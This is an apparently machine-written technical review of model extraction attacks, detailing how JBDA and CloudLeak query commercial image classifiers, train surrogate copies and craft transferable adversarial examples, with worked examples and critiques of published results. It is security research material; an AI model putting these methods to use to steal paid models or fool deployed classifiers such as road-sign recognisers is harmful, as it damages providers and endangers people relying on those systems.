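# Model extraction with adversarial examples: the JBDA and CloudLeak attacks

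## Classifiers behind a query interface, and adversarial examples

In model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model that they can query but not inspect. They send inputs to the model, collect the answers and train a second model on the pairs. Two attacks of this kind use adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them, to help choose what to send. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the earlier attack, JBDA (Jacobian-based dataset augmentation). CloudLeak, by Yu and others, followed in 2020.

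In both attacks, the attacker uses the unfinished copy to find which small changes to an input would most affect the copy's output, then has the original model label the changed input. The attacker hopes these labels will show where the original switches from one class to another, so that fewer labels are needed. This assumes that a change computed on the copy has much the same effect on the original.

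The original model is the *victim* and the copy is the *surrogate*. Papernot and colleagues call them the oracle and the substitute.

### What the attacker sees

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others run classifiers on their own machines and sell access to them, typically charging per query, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. The customer sends an input and receives an answer, but not the model's parameters.

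Internally the classifier computes a score for every class, and the scores usually add up to 1. For a photograph of a road sign they might be 0.62 for "stop", 0.30 for "yield" and 0.08 for "speed limit". Some interfaces return all three numbers. Others return only the top class, "stop", which is a *hard label*. If $O_j(x)$ is the victim's score for class $j$ on input $x$, the hard label is

$$\tilde O(x) = \arg\max_j O_j(x).$$

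A hard label reveals much less than scores do, because it stays the same when a change to the photograph lowers the score for "stop" from 0.62 to 0.55. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) looked at five services, four of which returned scores. JBDA assumes the harder case, in which the attacker sees only hard labels.

The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. An attacker who sees only hard labels has to locate it by finding two similar inputs with different labels.

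In the threat model of Papernot and colleagues, the attacker knows what kind of input the victim model takes and what classes it returns, but not its architecture, parameters or training data. The attacker also has a small number of sample inputs and may send the model any input. The attack is limited by the *query budget*, the number of inputs the attacker sends. Querying every possible input is infeasible, since even a small grey image of 784 pixels with 256 levels each can take about $10^{1888}$ forms. Cost was a weak limit in 2016, when Amazon charged a dollar for 10,000 predictions. Quotas and the chance that the provider notices the attack matter more.

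### How to make an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes a classifier assign $x + r$ to a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its permitted range. This problem is impractical to solve exactly for a neural network, and their approximate search was slow.

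Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with one step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the cost that training minimizes, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $y$ is the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which the cost rises for each component of the input. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every component by the same amount $\varepsilon$.

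A classifier with four inputs illustrates how FGSM works. Its weights are $(2, -1, 3, -2)$, and it answers "class 1" whenever the weighted sum of the inputs is positive. At $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ the sum is 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73 for class 1 under a logistic model. To raise the loss, FGSM lowers each input with a positive weight and raises each input with a negative one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the new input is $(0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7)$. The sum falls to $-0.6$ and the probability to 0.35, so the label flips.

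The sum fell by $\varepsilon$ times the total size of the weights, $0.2 \times 8 = 1.6$. Goodfellow and colleagues base their explanation of adversarial examples on the fact that this total grows with the number of inputs. In a linear model with 784 inputs and weights all of size $m$, FGSM moves the sum by $784\,\varepsilon m$. Random changes of the same size typically move it by only about $28\,\varepsilon m$, because they mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for FGSM to work. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a neural network.

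Projected gradient descent repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size. After each step it pulls back any component that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, so the total change stays within the same limit. It often starts from a random point inside that limit. It requires one gradient computation per step and usually finds more damaging inputs than FGSM, because it can follow the curvature of the loss function.

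The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that makes a classifier assign an input $x$ to a chosen wrong class. It minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,g(x+\delta)$, where $g$ measures how far that class is from being the classifier's prediction. The attacker searches over $c$ to balance the two terms. The attacker can also require the wrong class to outscore the others by a margin, which pushes the example further past the decision boundary but makes the perturbation larger. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) credits this attack with breaking defensive distillation, then the leading defence, within a year.

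All three methods need the model's gradient. An attacker who sees only the victim model's answers cannot compute its gradient, so the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient and hopes that the resulting adversarial examples also work on the victim.

### Three aims and their measures

An attacker may want a surrogate that does the task well, to avoid paying the victim's fee. The surrogate is then measured by its *accuracy*, the share of test inputs to which it gives the true label. If the attacker instead wants to study the victim through the surrogate, including the victim's mistakes, the measure is *agreement*, also called fidelity, the share of test inputs to which both models give the same label. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) links accuracy with theft and agreement with reconnaissance. An attacker may also want to use the surrogate to fool the victim,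 as Wang and Luan (2026) note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*. The measure is then the *transfer rate*, the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that the victim also misclassifies.

The accuracies of two models reveal little about how often they agree. Suppose the victim is right on 78 of 100 inputs and the surrogate on 76. If their mistakes never coincide, the victim's 22 and the surrogate's 24 fall on 46 different inputs, and the models agree on the other 54. If the surrogate repeats all the victim's mistakes with the same wrong labels and adds two of its own, they agree on 98. Any level of agreement between these two is also possible. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a surrogate can be more accurate than the victim and still match it poorly.

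Agreement on ordinary inputs also does not determine whether perturbations transfer. If the four-input classifier is again the victim and the surrogate has weights $(3, -1, -1, 1)$, both weighted sums are exactly 1.0 at $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, so the two models agree in label and score. FGSM on the surrogate yields $(0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3)$. The surrogate's sum drops to $-0.2$ and its label flips, while the victim's sum rises to 1.4, which increases its confidence in the correct label. The perturbation fails to transfer because the surrogate matches the victim's output at $x$ but not how that output changes as the inputs change.

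In published measurements, a surrogate's accuracy is only loosely related to how often its adversarial examples transfer to the victim. Papernot and colleagues trained two surrogates of a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, one with an accuracy of 81.20% and the other 67.00%. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the victim misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples from the more accurate surrogate and 78.72% of those from the other, so the surrogates differed by 14 points in accuracy but by less than 6 in transfer. Papernot and colleagues concluded from a further experiment on road signs that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated.

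Their own test of nine surrogate architectures on digits suggests the opposite. Accuracy and transfer rate had a correlation of about 0.88 across the nine, and the three surrogates without convolutional layers (the kind best suited to images) ranked lowest on both. Still, accuracy is only a rough guide to transfer and a poor substitute for measuring it, since two of those three had almost the same accuracy, 70.75% and 71.25%, but transfer rates of 54.45% and 43.48%, respectively.

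Transfer rates rise with the size of the perturbation, so a rate means little without its $\varepsilon$. Papernot and colleagues also count every perturbed test image, including any that the victim would have misclassified anyway. MetaMind's classifier was 94.97% accurate before the attack, so about five percentage points of its transfer rates could be ordinary error.

The three aims coincide when an extraction is functionally equivalent, which *SNIFF* (2020) defines as the copy returning the victim's output on every possible input. Such a copy has the victim's accuracy, agrees with it everywhere and shares all its adversarial examples. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* reports a direct attack that recovers the network instead of training a new one, with 100% agreement on both test samples and transferred adversarial examples. According to the same paper, training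 on the victim's answers does not reach that level of agreement, because randomness in training, including randomness from the graphics processor, keeps two runs from producing identical models.

### Early evidence that perturbations carry over

Szegedy and colleagues discovered that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that examples made to fool one classifier can also fool another. They made adversarial examples for each of six small digit classifiers and tested them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%, with the highest from a pair of linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training penalized large weights.

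Some of the mid-range figures overstate the effect. One heavily restricted linear classifier misclassified between 21.1% and 24.8% of the examples from four of the other models, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unperturbed training images. The two ordinary neural networks in the set give a clearer comparison because they made no errors on those images. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the examples from the larger one, and the larger network misclassified 6.6% of the examples from the smaller one. Random noise of greater size fooled neither, so the effect between these networks was real, but it was modest and depended on which network the examples came from.

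Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with larger, one-step perturbations. They compared an ordinary network with one given *adversarial training*, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples so that small perturbations no longer change its answer. Examples generated from the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples generated from the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

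In these experiments, nobody had trained one model to imitate another. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, says that an attacker who trains a model independently relies somewhat on luck for transfer, but one who trains it on the victim model's outputs can raise the transfer rate with more effort. Its example of the second approach is JBDA.

### Extraction by solving equations

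Tramèr and colleagues published their extraction attacks in the same year as JBDA and wanted something different, a near-exact copy. Their simplest attack needs scores. A logistic regression with two classes computes a probability $p$ from $d$ inputs by way of a weighted sum, and the formula is easy to invert:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta.$$

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the $d$ weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$, so the attacker can solve for the weights and the constant with $d+1$ suitable queries. On the datasets tested, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the victim models on every tested input.

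For a neural network, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to fit the parameters numerically. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters. The copy agreed with the victim on 98.68% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

In their discussion of this work, Papernot and colleagues give a much higher figure of 108,200 label queries to recover the 2,225 parameters. They appear to have combined two separate results. In the paper by Tramèr and colleagues, 108,200 is the average number of queries, over several networks, for a different attack that trains a surrogate on hard labels alone, using 100 queries per parameter. At that rate, the network with 2,225 parameters would take 222,500 queries. The label-only attack reached 99.16% agreement on test inputs.

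The correction matters for the comparison that Papernot and colleagues draw with their own attack, JBDA, which used 2,000 queries for surrogates with over 100,000 parameters. They concede that JBDA gives a weaker guarantee of accuracy, and Tramèr and colleagues put the agreement it aims for at about 80%. The two attacks had different goals, and a copy good enough to produce adversarial examples that fool the victim may need far fewer queries than a faithful one.

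Tramèr and colleagues also tried a form of *active learning* similar to JBDA. In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, here the ones the surrogate is least sure about. Against linear classifiers with two classes, this clearly beat random queries, reaching over 99% agreement with 827 queries on average. Against neural networks, it helped little at the query budgets they tested. But those networks and their inputs were small, so random points may have worked well enough. Papernot and colleagues had a much larger input space, and their surrogates failed to learn when they used random noise to choose query images.

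## How JBDA trains a surrogate from labels alone

Papernot and colleagues suggest that random noise probably failed as a source of queries because it does not resemble the inputs that the victim normally receives. In a handwritten digit, the bright pixels form strokes, so a bright pixel usually has bright neighbours. Gaussian noise sets every pixel independently, so it almost never produces anything like a digit. A digit classifier still has to assign each noise image to one of its ten classes, so a surrogate trained on those labels learns how the classifier divides up a region of the input space that contains no digits, and little about how it separates real ones.

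JBDA starts from a few realistic inputs and changes them in small steps, and the victim labels each changed input. Papernot and colleagues wanted to use few queries to obtain a surrogate whose decision boundaries lie close to the victim's, because they expected adversarial examples to transfer between two such models. They were not trying to match the victim's accuracy.

### The training loop

The attacker first collects a small seed set of inputs that represent the task. For digits, Papernot and colleagues suggest ten images per class. They tried two seed sets, one with 150 images from the MNIST test set and one with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad and converted to the MNIST format. They used the trackpad digits to check that the attack did not depend on having images from the same source as the victim's training data. Road signs needed more seeds, 500 or 1,000, because each colour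 image had 3,072 components, compared with 784 for a digit.

Next, the attacker chooses an architecture for the surrogate. The attacker can settle on a convolutional network just from knowing that the victim takes images and returns one of ten digits. The attacker can also train several surrogates and keep the one whose adversarial examples fool the victim most often, but comparing them requires more queries to the victim.

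The attacker then repeats three steps:

1. Send the victim every input in the set that has no label yet, and record the hard labels.
2. Train the surrogate on all the labelled inputs, from scratch.
3. Use the surrogate's gradient to make one new input from each input in the set, and add the new inputs to the set.

The attacker trains the surrogate from scratch each round, starting from new random weights. In the digit experiments, each round consisted of ten passes over the data.

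Two public implementations seem to skip this reset: *mnist_blackbox.py*, a tutorial script in the CleverHans library that Papernot and Goodfellow helped to write, and Wang and Ding's PyTorch version in *Adversarial Box*. Both build the surrogate once, before the loop, and keep training the same weights as the set grows. In the first round, both also train on the seeds' true labels from the dataset instead of labels from the victim. The CleverHans script keeps those true labels throughout, while Wang and Ding's code replaces them with the victim's labels after the first augmentation. Running either implementation therefore tests a slightly different attack from the published one.

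### The augmentation step

The new inputs come from the surrogate's Jacobian, the matrix that holds the derivative of every class score with respect to every input component. For a digit classifier, it has ten rows, one per class, and 784 columns, one per pixel. JBDA uses only the row for the class that the victim assigned to the input. If $F_j(x)$ is the surrogate's score for class $j$ and $\tilde O(x)$ is the victim's hard label, the new input is

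$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{\tilde O(x)}(x)\big).$$

The step size $\lambda$ was 0.1 in most of the experiments, a tenth of a pixel's range. If $S_\rho$ is the set after $\rho$ rounds, the next set contains all the old inputs and one new input for each:

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \{x' : x \in S_\rho\}.$$

As in FGSM, only the sign of each derivative counts.

Papernot and colleagues reason that the attacker needs more labelled points in directions where the model's output varies. The attacker wants to capture the victim's output but takes these directions from the surrogate, so this reasoning depends on the two models varying in similar directions. That is doubtful in the first round, because the surrogate has been trained only on the seeds. A step in a poor direction may waste a query, but it does not add a wrong label to the training set, because the victim labels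 the new input whichever direction it came from.

### Which way the step goes

The plus sign in the formula is puzzling, because a step along the gradient of a score raises that score. If the surrogate already gives an input the same label as the victim does, the step produces a new input that the surrogate puts in the same class with higher confidence. The new input is usually farther from the decision boundary, but an attacker who sees only hard labels learns most from queries close to the boundary.

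Suppose the surrogate has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and computes the score $2a - b$, where a positive score means class 1. At $(0.5, 0.6)$ the score is 0.4, and the victim also assigns class 1. The gradient is $(2, -1)$, so a plus step of 0.1 raises $a$ and lowers $b$, giving $(0.6, 0.5)$ with a score of 0.7. A minus step gives $(0.4, 0.7)$ with a score of 0.1, close to the boundary at zero. The victim's label for $(0.4, 0.7)$ would help the attacker check whether the two models' boundaries match there. The victim will most likely assign class 1 again at $(0.6, 0.5)$, so the attacker would learn little from that label.

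After two more plus steps, the input is at $(0.8, 0.3)$, with a score of 1.3. A second minus step instead crosses the boundary to $(0.3, 0.8)$, where the score is $-0.2$. If the victim labels this input "class 2", the next minus step lowers the score for class 2 and returns to $(0.4, 0.7)$. In this example, minus steps keep the queries near the boundary, while plus steps move them away from it.

The plus sign has the opposite effect where the two models disagree. If the victim had labelled $(0.5, 0.6)$ as class 2, a plus step would have raised the surrogate's score for class 2 and moved the point to $(0.4, 0.7)$, towards the surrogate's boundary. Disagreements may be common in the first rounds, when the surrogate is poor, and should become rarer as it improves.

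The rationale of stepping in directions where the output varies fits either sign. *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a follow-up by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), keeps the plus sign for surrogates that are neural networks or logistic regressions. For support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible margin, it uses a variant of the step with a minus sign. Papernot and colleagues keep $\lambda$ small in this variant so that the new inputs land near the decision boundary and not beyond it. Minus steps behave the same way in the two-input example.

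Public code does not resolve the question. The CleverHans script passes $\lambda = 0.1$ with the same sign in every round, but a separate function computes the step and could add or subtract it. Wang and Ding's code uses a plus sign, as in the published formula. The same line has the unexplained comment "???".

### Reversing the step every few rounds

The follow-up also introduced a refinement under which the attacker uses both signs. After every $\tau$ rounds, the attacker reverses the step:

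$$\lambda_\rho = \lambda \cdot (-1)^{\lfloor \rho/\tau \rfloor}.$$

With $\tau = 3$, the value used in the experiments, the attacker adds the step in rounds 0 to 2, subtracts it in rounds 3 to 5 and adds it again in rounds 6 to 8. The set keeps every earlier input, and without sampling the attacker creates a new input from each one in every round. The attacker would therefore first subtract the step from the seed at $(0.5, 0.6)$ in round 3, which gives $(0.4, 0.7)$.

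Papernot and colleagues tentatively suggest that reversing the step helps because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. After a few steps in the same direction, many pixels would leave this range, and the attacker has to clip them back to the limit. Most of a digit image is black background with a value of 0, so clipping undoes any downward step there. A heavily clipped input differs little from the one it came from, so its label adds little information. Reversing the step moves the pixels back into the range.

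The two-input example suggests another explanation, that the reversed rounds are the ones that bring queries close to the boundary. Papernot and colleagues compared alternating steps with plus steps alone, and both explanations predict the improvement they measured, so the comparison can't distinguish between them. Using minus steps in every round would be a more direct test. If clipping is the problem, it should also occur with minus steps alone, although less often if they keep turning back at the boundary.

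The attacker also has to choose $\tau$. Papernot and colleagues set it to the number of rounds after which augmentation no longer improves the surrogate much, and suggest a grid search as an alternative. They also tried shrinking $\lambda$ over time, but this made no substantial difference.

### How many queries the attack needs

Each round doubles the set, so $n$ seeds become $n \cdot 2^\rho$ inputs after $\rho$ rounds. After six rounds, the 100 trackpad digits grow to 6,400 inputs and the 150 MNIST seeds grow to 9,600.

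These totals assume that the attacker stores the victim's labels and queries only new inputs, as the CleverHans script does. The published pseudocode labels the whole set in every round, so an attacker who followed it literally would make 12,700 queries instead of 6,400. Wang and Ding's code also relabels everything, but the extra queries don't matter there because the victim runs on the same computer.

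Most of the queries fall in the last rounds, but the point at which more queries stop helping depends on the seeds. Against MetaMind's digit classifier, the surrogate that started from 150 MNIST images reached 24.86% accuracy when trained on the seeds alone and 80.36% after four doublings. The next two doublings raised the number of inputs from 2,400 to 9,600 but accuracy by less than one point. For the surrogate that started from trackpad digits, the same two doublings raised accuracy from 40.64% to 67.00%.

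Doubling the number of queries may not double the information they provide. Suppose retraining leaves the weights of the earlier two-input surrogate unchanged. After three plus rounds, one seed has become eight inputs, but they occupy only four positions, since stepping in rounds 0 and 2, for example, leads to the same position as stepping in rounds 1 and 2. Exact repeats are unlikely in a real attack, because retraining changes the gradient and a neural network's gradient also varies from place to place. But the new inputs are still variations on a hundred or so originals.

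To limit the number of queries, the follow-up added *reservoir sampling*, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list. The first $\sigma$ rounds proceed as usual. In each later round, the attacker picks only $\kappa$ inputs from the set and makes new inputs from those, which gives a total of

$$n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma).$$

With 100 seeds, $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, three ordinary rounds bring the set to 800 inputs, and every further round adds 400. Ten rounds take $800 + 7 \times 400 = 3{,}600$ queries, compared with $100 \cdot 2^{10} = 102{,}400$ without sampling. Six rounds take 2,000 queries, the number Papernot and colleagues used in some of their attacks on commercial services.

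The sampling procedure goes through the set once, putting the first $\kappa = 400$ inputs in a reservoir. Each later input may then replace a randomly chosen input in the reservoir, with a probability that falls as the list goes on. Every input has the same overall chance of selection, $\kappa$ divided by the size of the set, which is one half for 800 inputs and one third for 1,200. (Papernot and colleagues give the chance as one divided by the size of the set, which is correct only for $\kappa = 1$.) Reservoir sampling is designed for lists of unknown length, but the attacker knows how many inputs there are, so any method of drawing 400 at random would work equally well.

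### Agreement with five kinds of victim

To test the refinements, Papernot and colleagues trained five kinds of victim on 50,000 MNIST images: a neural network, a logistic regression, an SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar images in its training data. The victim can be any classifier that returns labels because JBDA uses only the surrogate's gradient, so only the surrogate has to be differentiable. Papernot and colleagues used a neural network and a logistic regression as surrogates and started each from 100 test images.

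The table gives the percentage of test images for which the surrogate and victim gave the same label at $\rho = 9$. "Alternating" means that the step reversed every three rounds.

| Surrogate and method | Neural network | Logistic regression | SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, plain JBDA | 78.01 | 82.17 | 79.68 | 62.75 | 81.83 |
| Neural network, alternating | 89.28 | 89.16 | 83.79 | 61.10 | 85.67 |
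| Neural network, alternating and sampling | 82.90 | 83.33 | 77.22 | 48.62 | 82.46 |
| Logistic regression, plain JBDA | 64.93 | 72.00 | 71.56 | 38.44 | 70.74 |
| Logistic regression, alternating | 69.20 | 84.01 | 82.19 | 34.14 | 71.02 |
| Logistic regression, alternating and sampling | 67.85 | 78.94 | 79.20 | 41.93 | 70.92 |

Reversing the step needs no extra queries, and it raised agreement for every victim except the decision tree. The gain was more than 11 points when a neural network copied a neural network and 12 points when a logistic regression copied a logistic regression, but only 0.28 points when a logistic regression copied the nearest-neighbour classifier.

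Sampling lost part of the gain in agreement but required far fewer queries. At $\rho = 9$, the formulas give 3,200 queries with sampling and 51,200 without. When both the target and the surrogate were neural networks, the refined attack with sampling reached 82.90% agreement, compared with 78.01% for plain JBDA, which used 16 times as many queries.

Papernot and colleagues write that surrogates trained with both refinements remain better than those trained with plain JBDA, but their table supports this for only eight of the ten pairs. The exceptions are the neural network that copied the SVM, where the refinements lowered agreement from 79.68% to 77.22%, and the one that copied the decision tree, where agreement fell from 62.75% to 48.62%. An attacker who does not know the victim's model type therefore cannot assume that sampling will not reduce agreement.

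The neural-network surrogate also had exactly the same architecture as the neural-network victim, an advantage a real attacker would lack. Even so, plain JBDA reached only 78.01%. By then the surrogate had 51,200 training images to the victim's 50,000, but all of them were derived from just 100 digits. The surrogate evidently learned much less about ordinary digits from synthetic variations than it would have from the same number of real images.

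Logistic regression was usually a weaker surrogate than the neural network, although with alternating steps it came within two points when the target was the SVM. Its agreement with the target levelled off sooner, after 800 queries by one account and 1,600 by the other, and it takes much less computation to train.

The decision tree was the hardest victim to copy in every row. A tree compares one pixel at a time with a threshold, so each flat piece of its boundaries depends on a single pixel, and its output jumps when a pixel crosses a threshold. Papernot and colleagues suggest that agreement could be low because the tree is not differentiable. This cannot be the whole reason, because they also list the SVM and the nearest-neighbour classifier as non-differentiable, and neural networks copied both well. The shape of the tree's boundaries may matter more. A JBDA step can change all 784 pixels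 at once, so when the tree's label changes, the attacker cannot tell which threshold the input crossed.

The decision tree can still be vulnerable when the surrogate copies it poorly. When Papernot and colleagues made adversarial examples using an independently trained logistic regression model, the tree misclassified 87.42% of them.

SVMs did badly as surrogates. With the variant that subtracts the step, an SVM agreed with an SVM victim on 79.80% of test images, but with a neural network on only 11.98% and with a logistic regression on 11.97%. Random guessing among the ten digits would agree on about 10%. Neither of the two refinements helped. Aiming queries at the surrogate's boundary is evidently not enough when the surrogate is a poor match for the victim, although Papernot and colleagues think the way SVMs are trained could also be a cause.

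### From the surrogate to adversarial examples

Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker no longer needs the victim's labels. They use the surrogate's gradient to compute an FGSM perturbation for each input they want the victim to misclassify, add it to the input and send the result to the victim. FGSM lowers the surrogate's score for the correct label, which is the opposite of the plus step in augmentation. The perturbation is also larger than the augmentation step, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ in the main digit tests.

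A larger perturbation can help an adversarial example transfer when the surrogate's boundary is slightly misplaced. Suppose the two-input surrogate's score is $2a - b$ and the victim's is $2a - b + 0.3$, so the surrogate has the right weights but lacks the offset. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ moves $(0.5, 0.6)$ to $(0.3, 0.8)$. The surrogate's score falls to $-0.2$ and its label flips, but the victim's score is still 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the input reaches $(0.2, 0.9)$, the victim's score also falls to $-0.2$, and the example transfers. A larger step would not necessarily help if the surrogate had the wrong weights, as in the earlier four-input example.

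Other ways of making adversarial examples can take the place of FGSM. Papernot and colleagues also used an earlier method of their own, which changes a few pixels by a large amount and aims for a chosen wrong class $t$. It ranks the pixels by how much raising each one would help class $t$ and hurt the others:

$$S(x,t)[i] = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Bigg|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\Bigg|.$$

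A pixel gets a value of zero if raising it would lower the score for $t$ or raise the combined score of the other classes. The original method changes pixels in rank order and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input. For the transfer attack, Papernot and colleagues made it continue until it had changed a fixed share of the pixels. The extra changes push the example further past the surrogate's boundary, which makes it more likely to cross the victim's too.

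The adversarial examples fool the surrogate more often than they fool the victim. In the road-sign experiment, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the surrogates misclassified more than 98.98% of the FGSM examples made on them, while the victim misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03%.

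## How CloudLeak crafts and uses its queries

In *CloudLeak*, by Yu, Yang and colleagues, the attacker makes adversarial examples while training the surrogate and uses them as queries, whereas a JBDA attacker makes them after training. The CloudLeak attacker perturbs an image until the surrogate misclassifies it, queries the victim model with the result, and trains the surrogate on the label it returns.

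Two other parts of the design are meant to save queries. The surrogate is a large network already trained on another image task, so it should need fewer new labels. The attacker is also supposed to send only the examples the classifier is least confident about, since these should lie near the decision boundary. Yu and colleagues wanted to copy networks with millions of parameters, which earlier attacks could not do with few queries. The label-only attack by Tramèr and colleagues used 100 queries per parameter. At that rate, a surrogate with 100 million parameters would take ten billion queries.

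### A pre-trained network as the surrogate

The convolutional layers of an image network turn pixels into features, first edges and textures, then larger patterns. The last few layers, which are fully connected, turn those features into class scores. Features learned on one image task are often useful for another, so a developer with little data can use *transfer learning*, keeping the convolutional layers of an existing network and retraining only the last few layers.

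Yu and colleagues started from four public networks: AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet50 and VGGFace. They used VGGFace, which could already recognize 2,622 people, to copy a facial expression classifier. They also built a variant of VGG19 by replacing its first fully connected layer with a new layer of 480 features. Each copy's final layer has one output for each of the victim's classes. The researchers advise attackers to pick a complex network trained on a related task. AlexNet, the oldest and simplest of the four, did worst in their tests.

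Retraining only the end of a network still leaves many weights to fit. For a victim with 43 classes, the last two layers of the VGG19 variant have $480 \times 4{,}096 + 4{,}096 \times 43$ weights, or about 2.1 million, but the attacker has only about 2,000 labelled images. If so few images are enough, it is probably because the frozen layers already give similar images similar features.

It is unclear how much pre-training contributes. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023), Liang, Li and Pang used a ResNet50 to copy commercial classifiers of facial expressions, starting either from random weights or from weights pre-trained on general photographs or faces. Pre-training raised the copies' agreement with the originals only marginally. It mattered far more for text, raising one language model's agreement with Amazon's sentiment classifier from 36.39% to 84.50%.

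By default, Liang and colleagues queried with 80% of each dataset, about 12,000 images for one of the main datasets, while Yu and colleagues mostly used between 500 and 2,500 images for CloudLeak. Pre-training may help image surrogates more when the attacker queries with so few images, but Yu and colleagues did not test this because all their surrogates were pre-trained.

### The training loop

The attacker needs a collection of images suited to the victim's task. In each round, they:

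1. Take a fresh set of images from the collection.
2. Perturb each image, using the current surrogate to compute the perturbation.
3. Send the perturbed images to the victim and record the answers.
4. Fine-tune the surrogate on the perturbed images and the victim's answers.

If $X_i$ is the set of images for round $i$, $f_s$ the surrogate, $f_v$ the victim and $G$ the method of perturbation, the training data for that round are

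$$D_i = \{(x', f_v(x')) : x' = G(f_s, x),\ x \in X_i\}.$$

Each image requires one query, because the attacker sends only the perturbed version. Ten rounds of 200 images take 2,000 queries, and an eleventh adds 200, whereas each round of plain JBDA doubles the total.

The surrogate keeps its weights from round to round, but in the published pseudocode it trains only on the newest data. Fine-tuning on new data can make a network worse on what it learned earlier. An attacker could guard against this by training on the answers from all rounds, which would take no extra queries.

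In the first round, the surrogate's new final layers have not yet learned the victim's classes, a problem the pseudocode does not address. The surrogate's labels are therefore arbitrary, so fooling it means little, and a method that follows the gradient of its class scores would start in an arbitrary direction. Using internal features instead has an advantage here because pre-training has already shaped them.

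### FeatureFool

Yu and colleagues developed FeatureFool for the perturbation step. It starts from the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed, which is hard to solve because the label depends on the pixels in a highly non-linear way. FeatureFool drops the requirement that the classifier give the wrong label and instead adds a penalty on the surrogate's internal features, on the reasoning that a classifier can give two images the same label if their features are similar.

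The attacker picks a *guide image* $x_t$ from a different class than the source image $x_s$. Let $\phi_K(x)$ be the features that layer $K$ of the surrogate computes for an image $x$. FeatureFool looks for the image $x'$ that minimizes

$$d(x', x_s) + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n.$$

The first term, $d$, measures how much the pixels have changed, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term, which is a *triplet loss*:

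$$\ell(x') = \max\big(D(\phi_K(x'), \phi_K(x_t)) - D(\phi_K(x'), \phi_K(x_s)) + M,\ 0\big).$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two sets of features. The loss falls as the features of $x'$ move towards those of the guide and away from those of the source, and it reaches zero once they are closer to the guide's than to the source's by the margin $M$. After that, only the first term matters, and minimising it keeps the change as small as possible.

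Yu and colleagues say that the triplet loss converges faster than simpler distance losses and produces a better attack, though they report no figures for the comparison.

CloudLeak minimizes the objective with L-BFGS, the same solver that Szegedy and colleagues had used. Like gradient descent, L-BFGS repeatedly changes the image in a direction that lowers the objective. It also uses the last few gradients to estimate how the objective curves, which helps it choose better steps. CloudLeak's version keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Crafting one query can take many gradient computations, while a JBDA step takes only one, but all of them run on the attacker's own computer.

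### What the margin controls

Suppose layer $K$ has a single feature, which is 0 for the source and 4 for the guide, and moving it to $p$ requires a visible change of $p^2$. For $p$ between 0 and 4, the triplet loss is $\max(4 - 2p + M,\ 0)$. It reaches zero at $p = 2.5$ when $M = 1$ and at $p = 3$ when $M = 2$, so a larger margin moves the image further towards the guide's class. In their conference slides, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) say that $M$ controls the confidence score and that the goal is a low score for the true class.

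However, the loss contains no class scores, so the attacker cannot tell from the margin where the surrogate's boundary is. If the surrogate switches class at $p = 2.8$, the image at 2.5 keeps its original label and the one at 3 is just across the boundary. The attacker would have to check the surrogate's output and adjust $M$ to get an image close to the boundary.

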